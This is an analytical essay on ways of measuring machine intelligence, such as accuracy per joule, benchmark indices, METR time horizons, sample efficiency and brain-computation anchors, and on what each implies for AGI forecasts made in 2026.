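Accuracy per joule can change even when the model and the chip stay the same. It was 11 to 20 times as high when a data-centre chip handled 64 questions at once as when it handled one, because the questions shared the energy used to fetch the model's weights from memory. A system's intelligence shouldn't depend on how many other people are using it at that moment. A defender of the measure could consistently say that the intelligence belongs to the model and the chip together, as a person's belongs to the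 whole brain, but the measure would still vary with the number of users.

Another problem is that very simple devices can have a very high accuracy per watt. A thermostat that ran on a thousandth of a watt and always switched the heating correctly would score 1,000, about 240,000 times GPT-OSS's score. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that a thermostat's purpose comes from its designer or user, whereas an organism's parts serve to keep the organism itself going. This difference is a good reason not to call a thermostat an agent, but accuracy per watt doesn't take it into account.

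A system can score well on any ratio of performance to power by using almost no power, even if it achieves very little. Giving every system the same broad set of tasks would rule out a thermostat, which can't answer questions about chemistry, but it wouldn't rule out random guessing. On a test with ten choices per question, a device that picked at random would get about 10% right. If it used a thousandth of a watt, its accuracy per watt would be 100, about 24,000 times GPT-OSS's.

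One remedy is to fix the level of skill, then compare the energy each system needs to reach it, as with sample efficiency. The guesser never reaches 70%, so it drops out of the comparison. Djordjevic's measure handles both devices differently, because neither learns anything. But a learning program that learned exactly the same things would score higher on a more efficient chip. He treats efficiency as separate from capability, so he doesn't have to conclude that the program had become more intelligent.

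Shared training raises a different difficulty. If a model performs $N$ tasks before its owner retires it, the energy per task is

$$E_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{learning}}}{N} + E_{\text{use}}$$

Suppose a model took as much energy to train as Llama 3.1 405B and uses 0.24 watt-hours for a task that takes a person ten minutes. Someone who does 48 such tasks a day, 230 days a year for 40 years, completes about 440,000 of them.

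| Worker | Tasks | Learning, per task | Use, per task | Total, in watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, brain only | 440,000 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Model | 1 billion | 21.6 | 0.24 | 21.8 |
| Model | 10 billion | 2.2 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Model | 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The model overtakes the person after about two billion tasks, which a popular service could reach within days. This supports Altman's side much better than evolution does, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while every person has to learn from the beginning. But the model is equally intelligent in all three rows. The number of customers determines whether the training was a good use of energy, but doesn't affect how well the model learns or reasons.

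### What energy can limit

These objections apply to energy as a measure of intelligence. Energy is much more useful for working out where a system can run, how many copies can run, and what they will cost.

A robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery could power a 20-watt computer for 50 hours but a 1,000-watt chip for only one, not counting the energy it needs to move. This is one reason cars and robots use much smaller models than data centres do. Energy also limited the evolution of brains. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons would transmit the most information at about 250 signals a second, but they average only four, which is close to the rate that transmits the most information per unit of energy.

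Power limits how many AI systems data centres can run. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second were enough for a system as capable as a person, a B200 could supply that using about 440 watts at its peak 16-bit rate, and a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 2.3 million such systems. At 10¹⁷ the same gigawatt would run about 23,000, and at 10¹³ about 230 million. These estimates leave out cooling and memory, so the real counts would be lower. A forecast of AI's effect on the economy has to account for this limit, since a system that can do any job won't replace many workers if there is only enough power for a few thousand copies.

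Measuring energy use also shows how much can be saved by using a smaller model where it is good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, sending each one to a small model on an Apple computer if that model could handle it, and otherwise to a large model in a data centre. Sorting every question correctly used 80% less energy than sending them all to the large model. Sorting 80% of them correctly, with the rest falling back to the large model, still saved 64%.

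Today's chips are too inefficient for Landauer's limit to restrict them. Even if one FLOP required erasing a thousand bits, a chip at room temperature could perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, roughly 150,000 times as many as a B200 at its 16-bit rate. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed that. The limit is more useful for setting an upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so the brain can't perform more operations than that if each one erases at least one bit. Carlsmith uses this argument to check his other methods, and estimates a less than 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

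## What each measure implies for forecasts of AGI

To forecast AGI, we need a measure that changes predictably and a level on it that counts as AGI. Few measures meet both requirements. ARC-AGI-3 came with a human baseline, but its scores have not risen predictably. A straight line through its best official scores of March and July 2026 would have reached 62.7% in early 2029, but GPT-6 Astra got that score in September 2026. Other measures change more smoothly, but nobody can say what level on them would count as AGI.

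### Extending a trend in task scores

The usual argument from task scores has three steps:

1. The best score will keep rising at its recent rate.
2. A system that reaches a certain score is AGI.
3. AGI will therefore arrive when the trend reaches that score.

The best score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 scores 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model from a year earlier, so growth may have accelerated again.

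The bigger problem is that the scale has no human reference point, so it's unclear what score would count as AGI. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 185 in August 2027, 200 in September 2028 and 225 in July 2030, but there is no basis for picking any of these as the date of AGI. Giving people the same tests wouldn't help much. Hardly anyone could match even GPT-5 across graduate science, competition mathematics and programming, so a threshold set by one person's score would probably mean AGI had already been reached. The tests also leave out much of what people do at work, such as learning a job over several months.

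Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, gives forecasters no human level to aim at, because models have long been better than people at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss trend in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both want to use loss to help decide when companies should slow down. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

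METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at least has a familiar unit. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while its earlier set of tasks had given 109 days. Its original estimate, for the period since 2019, was a doubling every seven months. The table extends the fastest and slowest of these trends from the 14.5 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

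| Task length taken as AGI | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | December 2026 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2027 | March 2030 |
| A career (80,000 hours) | February 2029 | May 2033 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, so each date in the middle column could be eight months earlier or four months later.

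None of the three lengths is an obvious choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to forecast from the horizon when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict.

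A horizon of a year also doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a year's work. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's curve, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten hours or less. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, according to its FAQ, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The FAQ also reports that AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

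Training can also raise the horizon more than it raises general ability. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, and most of those were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks. Companies already trained their models on such work because customers wanted it. METR has since added longer tasks, but its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

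The recent rate may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. Its median forecast was still three years to AGI. By autumn, the best evidence from inside a leading company pointed to growth speeding up.

### Forecasts from an accelerating trend

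METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

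The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The lower figure fits the public index better, since 1.4 times 14 points is about 20.

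At 1.9 times the old rate of 14 points a year, the public record would reach 200 in November 2027, ten months earlier than at the old rate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
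- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

All of them now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

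Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
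| Extend how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree partly because they rely on much the same evidence. Most use METR's estimate for Anthropic or Anthropic's own figures, so if the company is unusual or its figures are too high, most of the dates will be too early. The full model also has a poor record on this question. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the model is basically sound, but they haven't settled what was wrong with it. The forecast becomes later if the simulated futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

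Shane Legg forecasts an easier target, which he calls minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In late November 2026, Legg raised his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%. In an earlier interview, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

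Legg's forecast differs greatly from the AI Futures Project's, although their probabilities, 65% and 35–65%, are similar. A system that beat the best experts at virtually all tasks could also do what most people can, so the AI Futures Project must consider minimal AGI before 2028 at least as likely as TED-AI. Legg expects a gap of several years after minimal AGI, which would put anything like TED-AI in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap because it thinks that AIs doing research will speed up the development of their successors.

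Demis Hassabis is somewhere in between. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. Unlike Legg's minimal AGI, his standard includes the kind of invention that his general-relativity test requires.

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but most of what they predicted for the next six months happened within six to eighteen months. By contrast, *Grading AI 2027's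 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. The group is easier to learn from because it publishes its methods and revises its forecasts, but such large revisions in so short a time suggest that its latest date could also be wrong by a year or more.

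### If AGI has to learn as cheaply as a person

Learning efficiency has supported the opposite conclusion:

1. AGI must learn new things from about as little data as a person.
2. Today's models need thousands of times more, and making them bigger won't fix that.
3. No known method is close to fixing it.
4. AGI is therefore a long way off.

One version, from late 2025, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Its main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. By that argument's count, AlphaStar had practised for 60,000 years. A professional who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would accumulate only 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. When opponents find a new strategy, a person adapts within a few matches, while AlphaStar would have needed much more training.

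The argument then extended to work in general. Most jobs keep changing, and for many there is little to train on. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are available, for example, because the sessions are private. Companies therefore couldn't make up for slow learning with more data. Its evidence that language models couldn't cope with anything new was that they had never produced one correct and original idea in science, despite being trained on most of what people have published. The argument also included a proposed test, in which a model would be given a video game too recent to be in its training data, and a prediction that the model would fail.

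Models have since passed both tests. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, and the AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 were correct and new. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that a 16-year-old student solved some conjectures in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop. These results refute the claim that models never produce original ideas, but they don't show AI doing a scientist's whole job, because people still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies, according to VentureBeat.

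Models still need more training data than people do, but learning slowly in training doesn't necessarily prevent them from handling new things afterwards. A model can train on trillions of tokens to acquire general methods for learning, then apply them to a new task within a few dozen moves.

The argument also didn't justify a figure as low as one in a thousand. Suppose someone in 2025 was 95% sure that the argument was sound, and gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 if it wasn't. The total chance would then be at least 1.5% (5% of 30%), fifteen times the stated maximum.

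A narrower version of the argument is still credible. Puzzle games and mathematics give quick, clear feedback, but a therapist or negotiator may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, and has few similar cases to learn from. Frontier models improve with practice on Epoch AI's board game, but only modestly. If AI keeps improving slowly at work like therapy and negotiation, it could automate most office tasks long before it meets a definition of AGI that requires it to learn any job as a person does.

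Whether AGI must learn as efficiently as a person is a matter of definition, and even people who think it must can disagree about when it will arrive, depending on whether they count pretraining as experience. No frontier model is close if they count it, but otherwise Astra already meets the standard for small puzzle games, and the remaining work is to extend that to everything else. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so when a model passes one, researchers look for what is still missing. The tests can't be used to predict a date for AGI until researchers stop finding gaps.

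### Can a slow learner automate research?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the data gap is real but doesn't conclude that AI will have little effect soon. Much of what accountants, analysts and programmers do is similar from one job to the next, so companies can collect examples and train a model on them. Even very wasteful training can pay for itself when many customers use the model.

Patel expects AI to have more trouble in jobs where people regularly meet problems unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than now because AI makes them more productive. The leading AI companies hope to deal with such jobs by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently can do that. If it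 can't, office work could change quickly before people make the discovery that AGI depends on.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that inefficient learning hasn't prevented AI from doing a good deal of research. The company tracks how much of its research and development AI carries out, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the exact share deserves some caution, but rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise.

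In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, tries to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She starts from the doubled pace of overall progress. Progress comes from more computation and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computation still does, methods must now contribute three for the total to rise from two to four. She estimates that the researchers are working 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but allows for 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

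New methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model,

$$\text{rate of new methods} = \text{labour}^{\,a} \times \text{computation}^{\,1-a}$$

Cotra sets $a$ to one half, which gives labour and computation equal weight. If computation stays the same, finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speedup). Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

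The match is less impressive than it looks because the answer depends so much on $a$. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must rise about fourfold if $a$ is 0.7 and about 21-fold if it is 0.3. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still overestimate how much they help.

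Cotra then argues that better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The loop could slow if experiments need more computation than companies have, or if good ideas run out faster than AI's labour grows.

AI research also suits current models unusually well. Much of it is programming, many experiments produce results within hours, and researchers can measure whether a change helped. METR's doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. Finding many small improvements to current training methods takes a different kind of thinking from inventing a method that learns from as little data as a child gets. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that models that learn slowly can't speed up AI research, but only weakly against Patel's worry that they may not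 solve sample efficiency.

### Lifetimes of computation

Before models did much useful work, forecasters often compared computers with brains. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. It was about "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological "anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest was the computation all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Others were based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how long a model would have to act before it learned whether it had done well.

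She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated when someone could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, methods improved and companies spent more. Her median estimate was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance that it would take until after 2100. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He parodied the method by arguing that, because a brain runs on 20 watts, AGI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used estimates of the brain's speed to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but nobody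 had a program that could use it to produce intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for predicting a particular year.

The lifetime anchor is easy to check against current models. If a brain's work is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, and growing up takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is

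$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has therefore used a hundred lifetimes of computation. The table also shows the results at either end of Carlsmith's range.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 4.3 | 0.04 |
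| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 | 38 | 0.4 |
| A run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Frontier models don't seem to be far beyond the last row. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure includes later training with rewards, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post notes that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more.

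The forecast's weak assumption is that a machine needs about as much computation as one of the anchors. By 2024, several models had been trained with more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime without becoming AGI by most definitions, so that much computation is clearly not enough on its own. But AGI may not need the far larger amounts in Cotra's other anchors, because methods have improved much faster than she assumed. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two or three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it would halve nine times in six years, so 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2020. At Cotra's rate, it would achieve only as much as less than 10²⁷ FLOP with those methods.

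This supports Yudkowsky's point that the computation needed depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and it undermines one argument for late AGI. The sceptical case from 2025 cited the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating companies' past scale-up of training with rewards would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. But most of 2026's Claude models improved on their predecessors without anything like that increase.

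Relative to the number of words they learn from, brains also use far more computation than models. A human childhood includes about 200 million words, so the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵ per word. DeepSeek's model used about 1.3 × 10¹¹ per word, roughly 40,000 times less. Some of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving rather than language, but the gap still suggests that companies could move some way towards human sample efficiency by using more computation on less text, as the experiments with scarce data have begun to do.

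### Dates by measure

The dates below follow from each measure's own assumptions, and several of the targets are only examples.

| Measure | What would count as AGI | Where things stand | Implied date | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No agreed score; 200 as an example | 174 in November 2026 | November 2027 to September 2028 | A reason to prefer one score; a change in the rate |
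| METR's time horizon | No agreed length; a working year as an example | About 14.5 hours in February 2026 | October 2027 to March 2030 | Longer tasks, with people judging the whole result |
| Range of cognitive tasks | Legg: what most people can typically do | Very strong in mathematics and programming, weaker in learning over long periods | 65% before 2028 | Ordinary tasks that new models still fail |
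| Automation of research and expert work | AI Futures Project: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Whether other companies speed up as much as Anthropic |
| Efficiency on new tasks | ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it | Past the human baseline on small puzzle games | None | Results on ARC-AGI-4 and in unfamiliar jobs |
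| Data needed from the start of training | Adult human skill from about 200 million words | Models use over 100,000 times as many words | None, but probably later than the others | A general method that learns from a childhood's data |
| Brain computation | Cotra's lifetime anchor: about 10²⁴ FLOP | Up to about 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models of 2026 | Already past; 2050 in Cotra's full forecast of 2020 | Evidence that computation, not method, limits progress |
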